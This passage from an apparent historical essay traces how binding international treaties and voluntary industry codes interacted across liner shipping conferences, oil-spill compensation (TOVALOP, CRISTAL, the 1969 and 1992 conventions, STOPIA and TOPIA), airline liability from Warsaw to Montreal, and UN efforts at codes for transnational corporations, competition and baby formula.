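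The most serious dispute was over which cargo the convention's sharing rules covered. Article 2 applies them to "all goods", and the delegates had deleted the words "carried by the conference" from an earlier draft. Several developing states concluded that they could divide up the whole liner trade, including cargo on ships outside the conferences. Western and Eastern European states read the article as covering conference cargo only. Georgandopoulos sided with the developing states, and pointed out that more than two-thirds of the delegates had voted for the wording in a roll call near the end of the negotiations. But the convention's definitions and the separate resolution on independent lines support the narrower reading. The secretariat concluded that by its express terms the convention applied only to conferences.

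Both sides had prepared for this argument. At the end of the 1974 negotiations, the Group of 77's spokesman said member governments would have "full freedom of action" against independent lines that took cargo from their national lines. When the United Kingdom and the Nordic states joined the convention, they declared they would feel free to respond if another party shut out fair competition.

Governments also made more modest proposals for the review. The Community wanted to be able to join as a body, and Denmark wanted the text to say that the convention replaced national measures reserving cargo. The review seems to have changed nothing in the text. The United Nations' depositary record, *Convention relative à un code de conduite des conférences maritimes*, lists a correction to the English and French versions but no amendment.

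### Container ships and outsiders

While governments were ratifying the convention, container ships were replacing conventional ones. The new ships were expensive, so shipowners formed consortia to share vessels and the space on them. An exporter could buy transport from an inland factory to an inland warehouse on a single document, and an operator could send the goods by whichever combination of sea, road and rail was cheapest. By 1986 container ships with room for more than 4,000 standard boxes were sailing round the world. The sharing rule depended on knowing which two countries' trade a box belonged to, and this was harder to establish when cargo changed ships at large ports.

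There were also too many ships, which helped outsiders, companies that stay out of an arrangement and may gain from its members' restraint. The UNCTAD secretariat knew of trades in which outsiders carried at least half the cargo. In such a trade, a national line's claim to 40 per cent of the conference's cargo was at most 20 per cent of all liner cargo on the route.

The UNCTAD secretariat rejected the view that events had overtaken the convention. It expected the conferences to recover once they had adapted to the new technology, and noted that many outsiders had private understandings with them on rates and market shares. Conferences still carried most of the cargo on many routes serving developing countries. The secretariat also reported that conferences now hardly ever refused a national line and generally accepted that they should consult shippers before raising rates. It attributed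 some of this to the convention and to the conferences' fear of retaliation by governments. UNCTAD had promoted the convention and had an interest in crediting it, but the claim is plausible. Many developing states had begun direct talks with conferences on freight rates before 1983, and the conferences had accepted most of these procedures.

The conferences did not recover. The 1965 trade directory had listed about 360 of them, and by 2002 around 150 were left, according to OECD figures that Premti quotes. Those that remained still had 60 per cent of container capacity on the major trades, but they had less control over their members. From 1999 American law let any conference member sign a confidential contract with a customer, and the conference could not forbid it. In the 1990s the biggest lines also began to form global alliances, in which they shared ships but sold their services separately.

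This last change took much of the industry outside the treaty. The convention's definition of a conference requires "uniform or common freight rates", so it covers a consortium that charges common rates, whatever its name, but not an alliance whose members each set their own prices. The change bore out the American delegate's 1972 warning that shipping was changing too fast for a treaty.

### The end of conferences in Europe

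The Community at first exempted the conferences from its ban on cartels, under conditions set in 1986, letting them continue to fix rates. The European Commission reviewed the exemption in 2003 and found no causal link between common rates and reliable services. Conferences could no longer enforce their basic tariffs, though they still set surcharges together, and shipping lines outside the conferences often charged the same surcharges. The conferences' customers wanted the conferences abolished. The Commission also concluded that liner shipping did not differ enough from other industries to need protection from competition.

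The Council repealed the exemption in September 2006, and from 18 October 2008 conferences could no longer fix prices or regulate capacity on routes to and from the European Union. Consortia kept an exemption if they did not fix prices and kept their market share below a limit. The Commission expected the change to help exporters in developing countries, because they often sold cheap goods for which transport made up a large part of the cost. The convention had done more for those countries' shipping lines than for their exporters.

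The repeal left member states in an odd position. Premti explains that EU law has prevented them from fulfilling their obligations under the convention since that date, but does not oblige them to leave it. Six have given notice:

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1983 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| United Kingdom | June 1985 | October 2007 | October 2008 |
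| Bulgaria | July 1979 | December 2008 | December 2009 |
| Denmark | June 1985 | April 2009 | April 2010 |
| Netherlands (European part) | April 1983 | July 2011 | July 2012 |
| Belgium | September 1987 | October 2019 | October 2020 |

Both states whose ratifications brought the convention into force are on this list. The date of the Dutch departure comes from *Verdrag inzake een gedragscode voor lijnvaartconferences* (2011), in the Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad. The convention still applies to Aruba, a Caribbean part of the kingdom. Nine EU members, including France, Italy, Spain and Sweden, remain parties to a treaty they are not allowed to carry out. The United Nations counts 75 parties in all. No developing state has withdrawn, but the last states to accede were Liberia and Burundi, in 2005.

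### A right to cargo and the ships to carry it

In *The UNCTAD Liner Code*, Anthony Renouf predicted in 1980 that the convention would not shift the ownership of ships much. He expected states with small fleets to enter joint ventures with established shipowners, and foreigners to own the ships that flew those states' flags. Transport would cost more because the new partners would expect a share of the profits. The convention let a government recognise a joint venture as a national line if the country's own interests had a substantial stake and the company's head office and effective control were in one of the partner countries.

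The case for the convention is that it gave national lines a legal claim to conference membership and a share of the cargo. According to UNCTAD, conferences rarely refused these lines by 1986. The convention had covered most European routes for only a few months by then, so the prospect of binding rules probably had more effect than the rules themselves.

The evidence on ownership favours Renouf, although most of it is indirect. Some developing states went further than the convention allowed and reserved all government-controlled cargo for their own ships. Georgandopoulos, who sympathised with them, reported that this had little practical effect, mostly because they did not have enough ships. The convention gave lines a claim to cargo but no money to buy ships. It never applied to the trades of Japan or the United States, and in practice it covered outsiders' cargo only where a government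 was prepared to confront its trading partners over it. Premti concludes that the convention had "only limited practical application", mainly because it lacked worldwide support, but also because of the Brussels package and the spread of containers.

Fleet totals are a poor test of the prediction. The 56 states that had joined the convention by the end of 1982 owned less than a quarter of the world's liner tonnage in 1973, even including the Soviet Union and China, so the developing states in the group started from a low base. The United Nations' goal was for developing states to have 20 per cent of world tonnage by the end of the 1980s, but that included tankers and bulk carriers, which the convention did not regulate. A rise in tonnage under a developing country's flag could also simply reflect the use of flags of convenience.

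Renouf's prediction about costs is harder to support. Governments applied the treaty on so few routes that it can hardly have raised the price of transport generally. It might have raised prices if the developing states had won the argument over "all goods", since Georgandopoulos himself accepted that conference rates tended to be lower where outsiders competed.

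## Compensation for oil spills and air crashes, 1966–2003

Most of the big liner-shipping nations had tried to avoid a treaty, but tanker owners and oil companies expected treaties to replace the two voluntary codes they created in response to the first major tanker spill. When the codes ended in 1997, people in countries that had not joined the treaties lost a source of compensation.

### The Torrey Canyon

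On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran aground between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The ship broke up over the next twelve days, and the oil reached Cornwall, the Channel Islands and Brittany. A Liberian board of investigation blamed the master's negligence alone, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*.

Britain and France spent more than $16 million cleaning up after the Torrey Canyon spill, according to *Compensation for Oil Pollution at Sea* (1975), a comment in the San Diego Law Review. To recover it, they had to prove negligence or unseaworthiness, and even then the shipowner could limit his liability. The limit was about $2.8 million in Britain. In the United States it was the value of whatever had survived the accident, in this case one lifeboat worth $50. The owners denied liability and said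 that Britain had caused the pollution by bombing the wreck without permission. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021) reports that the two governments obtained money only by arresting sister ships in Singapore and Rotterdam. Each government settled for about £1.5 million.

The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked for an urgent meeting of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the UN shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In May 1967 its council listed 21 proposals for study, including one to make shipowners carry insurance and another to make them pay for pollution even if they had not been negligent. Work towards a treaty had therefore begun before the industry had a scheme of its own.

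### Who paid under TOVALOP and CRISTAL

Seven oil companies, including BP, Shell, Esso and Texaco, drew up the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). They owned much of the oil shipped by sea and many of the tankers, but also needed the independent tanker owners and the P&I clubs, the mutual associations through which shipowners insure one another. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the federation that ran the scheme, dates the agreement to 7 January 1969. The agreement took full effect that October, when the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined, and six months later it covered 80 per cent.

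A member whose tanker spilled oil had to clean it up or repay governments for doing so. The limit was $100 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's size) or $10 million, whichever was less. Private victims received nothing. The Torrey Canyon measured 61,263 gross tons, so its owner would have owed at most $6.1 million, well under half of what the two governments had spent.

Accounts of the scheme differ on whether an owner had to be at fault to be liable. ITOPF says TOVALOP imposed strict liability, or liability without fault, from the beginning. Marchand (2017), in *The International Law Regarding Ship-Source Pollution Liability and Compensation*, treats this as one of the scheme's innovations. But in 1975, while the original text was still in use, *Compensation for Oil Pollution at Sea* cited a clause that let an owner defeat a government's claim by disproving negligence. Wood (1975), in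 *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution*, also wrote that the scheme covered only negligent spills. The 1975 descriptions are probably more accurate because they rest on the original clauses. The later accounts may reflect a 1978 revision, or the rule that let owners recover their own clean-up costs whether or not they were to blame. Even a scheme limited to negligence helped governments a good deal, because they no longer had to prove what had gone wrong on a foreign ship.

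In 1971 the oil companies added a second scheme, the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution (CRISTAL). Cargo owners paid for it, and it covered private losses as well as clean-up costs. Its ceiling was $30 million per spill, less whatever the tanker owner had to pay.

Suppose an 80,000-ton tanker lost its cargo, the government spent $8 million on the clean-up, and fishermen and hotels lost $30 million. Under TOVALOP the tanker owner would repay the government's $8 million, the most he could owe for a ship of that size. CRISTAL would subtract this from its $30 million limit, leaving $22 million for the fishermen and hotels, $8 million less than they had lost. Wood pointed out that CRISTAL also subtracted the tanker owner's own clean-up costs, so private victims of a big spill might get little or nothing. CRISTAL paid nothing if the ship was outside TOVALOP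 or the oil did not belong to a member company. Neither scheme paid for ecological damage.

CRISTAL rarely had to pay. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from the tanker owners' federation, counted about 100 spills in six years that might have qualified, and found that other sources had provided enough compensation in most cases. The count could not include losses that the rules left out, so the federation went too far in taking it as a sign that oil spills did limited damage.

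### Two conventions and a rewritten code

When governments met in Brussels in November 1969, they had two drafts to work from, one by an IMCO working group and one by the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers. They argued most about the basis of liability. According to Serena (1981), in *Civil Liability of the Shipowner for Oil Pollution Damages*, many delegations wanted shipowners to pay only if they were at fault, though owners would have to prove they were not. A majority preferred strict liability but disagreed on whether it should fall on the ship or the cargo. The compromise made the shipowner strictly liable, with enough exceptions that insurers could offer as much cover as they would have for liability based on fault.

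The result was the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage. It covered private losses as well as governments' costs, up to about $134 per ton or $14.1 million. An owner could avoid liability only by proving that the spill had a cause such as war, an exceptional natural disaster, sabotage or a government's failure to maintain navigational lights. In December 1971 a second treaty, the Fund Convention, created an international fund to raise the maximum compensation to $30 million. Every company that received more than 150,000 tons of oil a year by sea in a member state paid into the fund.

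ITOPF says the two industry schemes provided the basis for the two conventions. This is doubtful for TOVALOP, since IMCO's council had proposed compulsory insurance and liability without negligence more than a year before the scheme existed. The claim is more plausible for CRISTAL, which began some months before the Fund Convention and had the same ceiling and source of money. But companies and governments were working on the problem at the same time, so the influence could have gone either way.

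The Civil Liability Convention entered into force on 19 June 1975. Only eight states had to join, five of them with at least a million gross tons of tankers each. The Fund Convention followed in 1978. Both industry schemes, TOVALOP and CRISTAL, were supposed to be temporary, and CRISTAL's contract was to end automatically when the Fund Convention took effect. But few states had joined the conventions, and dropping TOVALOP would have left most of the world's coasts without any scheme.

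The owners' federation set up a sub-committee in October 1975 to decide what to do. Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* describes the discussions. The members agreed that the old text should be phased out, and most wanted to replace it with one giving the same cover as the convention. The P&I clubs were unenthusiastic, objecting that countries which had not bothered to join the convention would receive its benefits without its burdens, such as the duty to certify ships' insurance. They also doubted that a private scheme could make all the victims of a spill claim against a single limited sum, as a court could under the convention.

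The owners went ahead, and the revised TOVALOP, which contained most of the Civil Liability Convention's terms, took effect on 1 June 1978. The oil companies changed CRISTAL in the same way to match the Fund Convention. By then TOVALOP covered 98 per cent of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, while only 32 states had ratified the Civil Liability Convention.

Larger spills soon made the treaty limits look too low. The Amoco Cadiz lost 223,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978. States agreed on amendments to raise the limits in 1984, but these never entered into force. New versions of both conventions, adopted in 1992, took effect on 30 May 1996.

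Developing states had much less influence on these treaties than on the liner convention. Britain had asked for the first talks, and Serena describes the main conflict as one between maritime states, which wanted little regulation, and coastal states, which wanted more. Developing states had interests on both sides. Liberia and Panama registered large numbers of foreign-owned ships, while others had fisheries and beaches near the tanker routes. The Group of 77 had demanded a liner treaty, but no comparable common programme from the group drove these negotiations. Many developing states joined late or not at all, and until 1997 the voluntary schemes reduced the disadvantage of staying out.

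### The day before and the day after

In November 1995 the tanker and oil industries decided to end both schemes, TOVALOP and CRISTAL, according to *Liability and Compensation for Ship-Source Oil Pollution*, a report for UNCTAD (Asariotis and Lavelle, 2012). The members of the tanker owners' federation voted for this on 6 November 1996, according to a circular from the P&I club Gard (*TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL*, 1996). Cover stopped at noon GMT on 20 February 1997.

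Knott (1997) reports in *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* that when the voluntary schemes ended, TOVALOP's members owned 97 per cent of the world's tanker tonnage and CRISTAL covered 80 per cent of bulk oil cargoes. An IMO official told Knott that the schemes had outlived their usefulness. But only 97 of the IMO's 155 members had joined the Civil Liability Convention. Iran, Iraq, Angola, Libya, Argentina and the United States had not, though the United States had its own Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

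Suppose that a 50,000-ton tanker spilled oil off Angola on 19 February 1997 and caused damage of 50 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR). The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, then worth a little under $1.40. Under the last version of CRISTAL, by then called the *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* (1994), the tanker owner's share was SDR 21.9 million (SDR 3 million for the first 5,000 tons and SDR 420 for each further ton). CRISTAL then paid the rest, up to a combined total of SDR 61.3 million for a ship of that size. Fishermen, hotels and the government could recover the whole SDR 50 million if a CRISTAL member counted as the owner of the oil and none of the contract's exceptions applied.

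If the ship had spilled its oil on 21 February instead, the victims would have had only Angolan law and whatever assets they could reach. The insurer Sedgwick warned that an owner and his insurers might now "walk away", leaving the state to sue a company whose only asset was a wreck. Britain had been in a similar position in 1967, except that it had found a sister ship to arrest.

The change also affected states that had joined the Civil Liability Convention but not the Fund Convention, because CRISTAL had provided their second layer of compensation.

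| Where the tanker spilled its oil | 19 February 1997 | 21 February 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| State outside both conventions | Owner SDR 21.9 million, CRISTAL SDR 28.1 million | Whatever local law allowed and the victims could collect |
| State in the Civil Liability Convention only | Owner SDR 21.9 million, CRISTAL SDR 28.1 million | The owner's share under the convention |
| State in both 1992 conventions | Owner SDR 21.9 million, international fund SDR 28.1 million | The same |

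The owner's share is the same in the first and last rows because the companies' 1994 contract copied the limits of the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, two years before that convention took effect. In states that had joined both 1992 conventions, victims could claim up to SDR 135 million in total, more than CRISTAL had ever offered.

Some public authorities had come to rely on the voluntary scheme. Some ports would not let a tanker load or unload without a TOVALOP certificate. The American Club's *Circular No. 1/97* (1997) advised owners to keep a copy of the circular on board to explain why the certificates no longer existed. The ports would have to ask for convention certificates instead.

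Sedgwick reported that many in the industry hoped the end of the schemes would push the remaining states into joining. The P&I clubs had made a similar argument in the 1970s, when they objected that countries had less reason to ratify while the industry gave them comparable cover for free. Membership did rise, and by March 2025, 145 states had joined the 1992 Civil Liability Convention and 122 the 1992 Fund Convention, according to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025). It is hard to say how much of this was due to the end of the schemes, because the treaties had also become more generous. In the 23 states that have joined only the Civil Liability Convention, victims of a spill still cannot claim from the international fund.

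### STOPIA and TOPIA

After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, governments added a third layer of compensation, the Supplementary Fund, which raised the total to SDR 750 million for states that chose to join it. Oil receivers would pay for this fund, as they did for the existing one. Some governments wanted to revise the conventions so that shipowners paid more, and shipowners offered to pay more by contract instead.

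Under the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), owners of tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons repay the 1992 Fund for part of the compensation it pays to victims. This brings the owner's share up to SDR 20 million, the sum that the convention's own limit reaches at 29,548 tons. If a 5,000-ton tanker causes damage of SDR 30 million, the convention requires the owner to pay SDR 4.51 million and the fund to pay SDR 25.49 million. The owner then repays the fund SDR 15.49 million. The victims receive the same amount, but the share that oil companies pay through the fund falls to SDR 10 million. Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), owners of tankers of any size repay half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays out. No spill had required money from that fund by April 2025.

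The first version of STOPIA took effect in March 2005. A wider version replaced it on 20 February 2006, when TOPIA also began, and amended texts of both agreements took effect on 20 February 2017 after a review of ten years of claims. Gard's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2006) explains how they work. The agreements are voluntary in that no treaty requires them, but nearly all tankers insured by the main P&I clubs join automatically, and an owner who left would normally put his pollution cover at risk. English law governs the agreements, and the funds can sue to enforce them. If either side's share of the costs rises above 60 per cent over the review period, the clubs must adjust the terms.

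In October 2005 the fund's member states dropped the plan to revise the conventions. Gard says many did so because they were relying on the shipowners' offer, which makes this a case of companies using a voluntary agreement to avoid a change in treaty law. However, a working group had already spent four years on the revision without reaching consensus, so it might have failed anyway. The offer was also substantial. The fund's secretariat calculated that, under the new terms, shipowners would have borne 51 per cent of the cost of spills from 1978 to 2003 and oil receivers 49 per cent.

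### Airlines and the Warsaw limits

Airlines, by contrast, already had a treaty, but it was out of date. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited an airline's liability for a passenger's death to 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300 in the 1960s. Relatives could get more only by proving wilful misconduct, and the airline owed nothing if it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident. A 1955 protocol doubled the limit, but the United States considered even that too low. In November 1965 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention.

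The airlines responded with a private agreement. The Warsaw Convention allowed an airline and a passenger to agree on a higher limit, so airlines could raise it in their ticket conditions without a treaty amendment. In May 1966 the main international airlines accepted a limit of $75,000, including legal costs, on journeys to, from or through the United States. They also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures. The United States withdrew its notice just before it took effect. American regulators later made the agreement compulsory for airlines serving the country.

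This arrangement left two passengers on the same aircraft with different rights if only one had a ticket that included the United States. Governments drew up protocols in 1971 and 1975 to raise the limit for everyone, but neither entered into force. In 1992 Japan's airlines voluntarily gave up the limit. On 31 October 1995 members of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, began signing an agreement to do the same worldwide, and more than a hundred airlines eventually joined. The terms that put it into practice required an airline to pay proven losses up to SDR 100,000 whether or not it was at fault. Above that sum, it could still defend itself by showing that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the damage.

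The Montreal Convention of 28 May 1999 turned a very similar scheme into law. If a passenger's family proves a loss of SDR 400,000, the airline must pay all of it unless it shows that the accident was not due to its negligence or was solely someone else's fault, in which case it still owes SDR 100,000. The convention also required airlines to carry adequate insurance and let many families sue in the passenger's home country. It needed 30 ratifications, regardless of those countries' share of air traffic, and entered into force on 4 November 2003.

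Developing states had more influence here than on the oil conventions, but they used it mostly to protect their airlines. Many feared that unlimited liability would make insurance too expensive for small carriers. African delegations favoured a system in which families with the largest claims would have to prove that the airline was at fault. They did not get it, but they accepted the final package. Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico and Peru were among the first 30 states to ratify.

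The new treaty also left a gap, because it covers a one-way journey only if both the departure and destination countries have joined. On other routes, the old Warsaw limits could still apply. But airlines could keep their waivers in their ticket conditions, so passengers on those routes did not suddenly lose protection, whereas victims of an oil spill could in 1997.

### Why the companies accepted treaties

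A treaty can suit companies that already follow a code if it puts their competitors under the same rules. Few tanker owners were outside TOVALOP, so this mattered more to the oil companies. CRISTAL's members paid for the scheme while the owners of about a fifth of oil cargoes did not. Under the Fund Convention, every large receiver of oil in a member state had to contribute. The Civil Liability Convention also covered shipowners outside TOVALOP, because a tanker needed proof of insurance to enter a member state's ports even if its own flag state had not joined. The Montreal Convention similarly bound all airlines on the routes it covered, including those that had never signed the 1995 agreement.

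The companies also wanted limits they could insure. This was a real constraint in 1969, but insurers probably overstated it. They told a US Senate subcommittee that year that they would not cover proposed limits of $450 per ton and $15 million. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* dismissed such statements as self-serving. By late 1974, according to *Compensation for Oil Pollution at Sea*, a broker was quoting about $8,000 a year for $20 million of pollution cover on a 200,000-ton tanker, less than 1 per cent of a foreign tanker's running costs. The need for insurance explains why the companies wanted a limit, but not why it had to be so low.

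The fear of separate national laws is the best documented motive. Several American states passed their own laws on oil spills around 1970, and Wood records that oil companies and shipowners fought them in state and federal courts. In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld Florida's law. The Civil Liability Convention offered protection from such laws, because a country that joined could not impose further liability on the shipowner for the same damage. Airlines had faced the same pressure from the American notice of 1965, and faced it again in 1997, when the European Union required its own carriers by law to give up the Warsaw limits.

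Some critics in the early 1970s thought the oil industry had set up its two schemes to pacify legislators and prevent stricter rules. The schemes may well have been meant to discourage national laws, but they are less likely to have been meant to prevent a treaty, because CRISTAL's contract named the Fund Convention as the event that would end the scheme. By the time each treaty took effect, the leading companies were already paying on roughly its terms, so the treaty cost them little more and gave them some protection from other claims.

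That protection has been incomplete. The United States never joined the oil conventions, and after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989 it passed the kind of separate law the companies had feared. Courts in member states have also gone beyond the treaty limits. Marchand describes how Spain's Supreme Court held the owners of the Prestige liable without limit, and their P&I club liable for up to $1 billion.

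## Company codes that did not become treaties, 1974 to the present

Tanker owners and airlines accepted treaties partly because they feared a patchwork of national laws. Most other multinational companies, and the governments of the rich countries where they were based, saw less to gain from a treaty on company conduct. In May 1974 the UN General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, which was to include an international code of conduct for transnational corporations, companies that control operations in more than one country. Developing states wanted the code to be binding, but almost two decades later they did not have even a voluntary one.

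### The United Nations code on transnational corporations

The demand owed much to a scandal in Chile, where the American company ITT had interfered in national politics. President Salvador Allende raised it in a speech to the General Assembly in December 1972. Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, adds that many developing states had only recently become independent and had gained confidence from the oil exporters' success in 1973. Sauvant interviewed negotiators from several sides and worked for the UN centre that serviced the talks.

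The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide association of companies, had already issued voluntary guidelines for international investment in 1972, updating a 1949 code on the fair treatment of foreign investments. The guidelines gave the UN negotiators an idea of what companies would accept.

A new UN commission made the code its highest priority in 1975 and decided to adopt it by consensus. A working group under Sten Niklasson of Sweden met 17 times between January 1977 and May 1982. Niklasson recalled that many delegations arrived knowing very little about the practical issues.

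Almost all developing states received foreign investment but made very little of it themselves, about 2 per cent of the world total in the early 1980s. The rich states already had OECD rules for investment among themselves. They were more worried about their companies' property in developing countries, where nationalisations had peaked in the early 1970s. Each group therefore wanted firm rules for the other side and loose ones for its own:

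| | Developing states | Rich states |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of companies | Binding rules, with strong international supervision | Voluntary guidelines, with weak supervision |
| Treatment of investors by governments | National law, with weak supervision | International law, with strong supervision and access to arbitration |

Under the developing states' proposals, if a government nationalised a foreign-owned copper mine, its own courts would settle any dispute over compensation under its own law. The rich states' proposals would let the owner claim "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation under international law and take the government to international arbitration. Latin American states objected most strongly to this, because they held that a foreign investor should have no more rights than a local one.

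The legal form of the code depended on this bargain. Developing states would not accept binding rules on investors as strict as those the rich states wanted. The rich states thought that international rules could bind governments but that rules for companies should remain recommendations. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered to make a major effort to agree on principles but said that a binding treaty did not seem possible in the near future. The drafters left "shall" and "should" side by side in brackets, and most negotiators tacitly expected a voluntary code. The United States feared that American courts might use even a voluntary code against companies.

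The rich states had meanwhile adopted the OECD guidelines in 1976, and the ILO followed in 1977 with a voluntary declaration on labour questions. Trade unions in rich countries had pressed for international rules because they feared that companies would move jobs abroad, and the two texts met some of their demands. Kari Tapiola, who took part in the UN talks for the trade unions, later called the OECD guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code. In *International Antitrust Codes and Multinational Enterprises* (1979), Joel Davidow wrote that the Western countries and Japan issued the guidelines partly to stay ahead of the United Nations. His account is better evidence of pre-emption, because he was an American delegate to related talks at UNCTAD and wrote while they were still going on.

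The OECD guidelines had some practical use. Trade unions brought 11 cases to the OECD in 1977, the first year they could, and between 2000 and 2013 unions and campaign groups took about 300 complaints to the government offices that handle them. But these offices could not impose penalties.

By 1982 the UN working group had agreed on two-thirds of the code's 71 provisions. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* puts the share at about 80 per cent when the talks ended. The code was further from adoption than these figures suggest, because the unresolved provisions included those on international law, nationalisation and the settlement of disputes, and no part of the text would be final until states had agreed on all of it.

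### Debt and the competition for investment

Mexico's debt crisis broke out in August 1982, three months after the working group's last session, and soon spread to other developing countries. Indebted governments needed money they would not have to repay, and foreign investment was one of the few sources. Many were also giving up on replacing imports with local products and trying to export more, which multinational companies could help them do. During the 1990s, about 95 per cent of the 1,641 changes governments made to their rules on foreign investment were meant to attract it.

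The debt crisis helps explain why developing states stopped trying to break the deadlock, though it came too late to have caused it. Governments in Britain and the United States had also turned against regulation, and they had found another way to protect their investors, the bilateral investment treaty. In such a treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let those investors take disputes to arbitration. There were 131 of these treaties by 1980 and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. They gave rich states the protection they had wanted from the UN code, without any guidelines for companies. Developing states that had rejected such terms as a group accepted them one at a time, when each was competing with the others for investors.

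Negotiators kept trying to find a compromise. In 1985 a group of advisers from business, trade unions, campaign groups and universities agreed on wording for the main disputed clauses, on the assumption that the code would be voluntary. Their agreement suggests that the demand for a binding text had been an obstacle, but dropping that demand was no longer enough to get the code adopted. In May 1990 the chair of the talks, Miguel Marin-Bosch of Mexico, asked the Western states for wording they could accept and put it into the draft. Britain and the United States still rejected the draft.

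In March 1991 the US government instructed its embassies to build support for ending negotiations on the code, which it called "a relic of another era". It told diplomats to approach the officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the United Nations. In consultations in July 1992, neither rich nor developing states wanted to continue, and the UN formally closed the matter a year later.

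In liner shipping, developing states had used a majority vote to decide that the convention would be binding before drafting began. The commission's decision to seek consensus on the UN code gave the companies' home states a veto. A treaty adopted over their objections might have added little, because the home states could have refused to join it and developing states could already regulate the companies on their own territory under national law. The liner convention, by contrast, gave developing states' ships a right to join shipping conferences and share the cargo, which those states could not easily have secured alone.

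The rich states could not agree on a broad investment treaty either. In the 1990s the OECD tried to negotiate one that would protect investors and open markets to them. The United States alone had about 500 pages of reservations, and campaigners objected that the treaty gave companies rights without responsibilities. The OECD gave up in 1998. Picciotto points out that investors' rights under bilateral treaties were legally binding, while most international standards for their conduct were not.

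### The 1980 rules on restrictive business practices

The developing states did get an agreed text in a narrower field, restrictive business practices. These are ways companies limit competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or abusing a dominant position. Governments had tried to write international rules on them in 1948 and again in the early 1950s. According to Lianos, in *The Contribution of the United Nations to the Emergence of Global Antitrust*, the United States withdrew its support both times.

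When UNCTAD took up the subject in the 1970s, the developing states wanted a treaty that would cover only transnational corporations and make contracts that broke its rules unenforceable. The United States said it would support rules only if they were voluntary, treated foreign and local companies alike, and applied to states as well as companies. According to Davidow, it set the last two conditions because it wanted predictable rules based on the competition law it shared with Western Europe and Japan, and did not want to stretch that law to serve development goals.

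Their differences were clearest on multinational groups. An American parent company might forbid its Kenyan subsidiary to export to Uganda because another subsidiary supplies that market. Developing states wanted to treat such a ban as a restrictive practice because it held back Kenyan exports. Davidow feared that this rule would discourage companies from investing at all, and suggested covering such bans only where a dominant group used them to entrench its position or harm a rival.

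Davidow expected the voluntary form to win because some developing states became less keen to be bound once Western delegates insisted that the rules cover state enterprises and guarantee companies fair procedures. Davidow had an interest in presenting the outcome this way, but was right that the rules would be voluntary. A UN conference agreed on a voluntary set of principles and rules in April 1980, and the General Assembly adopted it in December. The rules covered all companies, as the rich states had wanted, and asked governments to take account of developing countries' needs when applying them. The text barred the group of experts that monitored it from judging individual companies or governments.

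The Group of 77 was still interested in a binding text. In April 1985, SUNS (1985), a news service on trade and development negotiations, reported that the group was proposing to make the rules legally binding and set up a special committee to monitor them. Western and Eastern European states generally opposed a binding text. SUNS reported that at the review conference that November, Egypt's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, accepted that the rules were not law but argued that states were morally bound to carry them out. UNCTAD still lists the rules among its non-binding instruments.

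The rules may have had more effect on national law than on companies directly. In 1979, by Davidow's count, more than a hundred countries had no competition law. By 2001 about 80 had one, including some 50 developing and formerly socialist countries. UNCTAD's secretariat had drafted a model law and trained officials, and Sauvant gives it much of the credit. Sauvant also mentions privatisation and the collapse of central planning, which would have given many of these countries a reason to pass such laws anyway.

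Although the United States insisted on voluntary rules for other subjects, it proposed a binding treaty against bribery in 1976, as *The United States and the Issue of the Binding or Voluntary Nature* (Davidow and Chiles 1978) notes. The Senate had asked for one because companies that paid bribes had an unfair advantage over those that did not. This time the other rich states and the developing states showed little enthusiasm, and the General Assembly took no action on the draft in 1979. The OECD convention on bribery followed 18 years later. The competition rules lacked such support because no important home state thought its companies would gain if a treaty bound their rivals.

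### Two codes for baby formula

Baby formula was a more promising subject for binding rules because it was one product with few manufacturers, and the harm was easy to explain. Mothers in poor countries who gave up breastfeeding often had to mix the powder with unsafe water, or diluted it to make it last. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published a pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*, that blamed the companies' marketing. Nestlé and other manufacturers formed an international council in November 1975 and issued a code of ethics for its members.

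The industry's code did not satisfy its critics. American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977, and a US Senate subcommittee held hearings in 1978. In October 1979 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, brought together governments, companies, campaigners and scientists, who agreed that there should be an international code. The WHO and UNICEF drafted it, consulting the companies but not giving them control of the text. Under the new code, manufacturers were not to advertise formula to the public or give free samples to mothers, and it limited what they could give to health workers.

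The WHO could make binding rules without a treaty. Its constitution allows the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, to adopt regulations on certain subjects, including the advertising and labelling of some health products. These regulations bind every member state that does not opt out in time. The assembly can also adopt recommendations, which are not binding. The WHO's executive board proposed a recommendation, largely because it hoped every state would support it.

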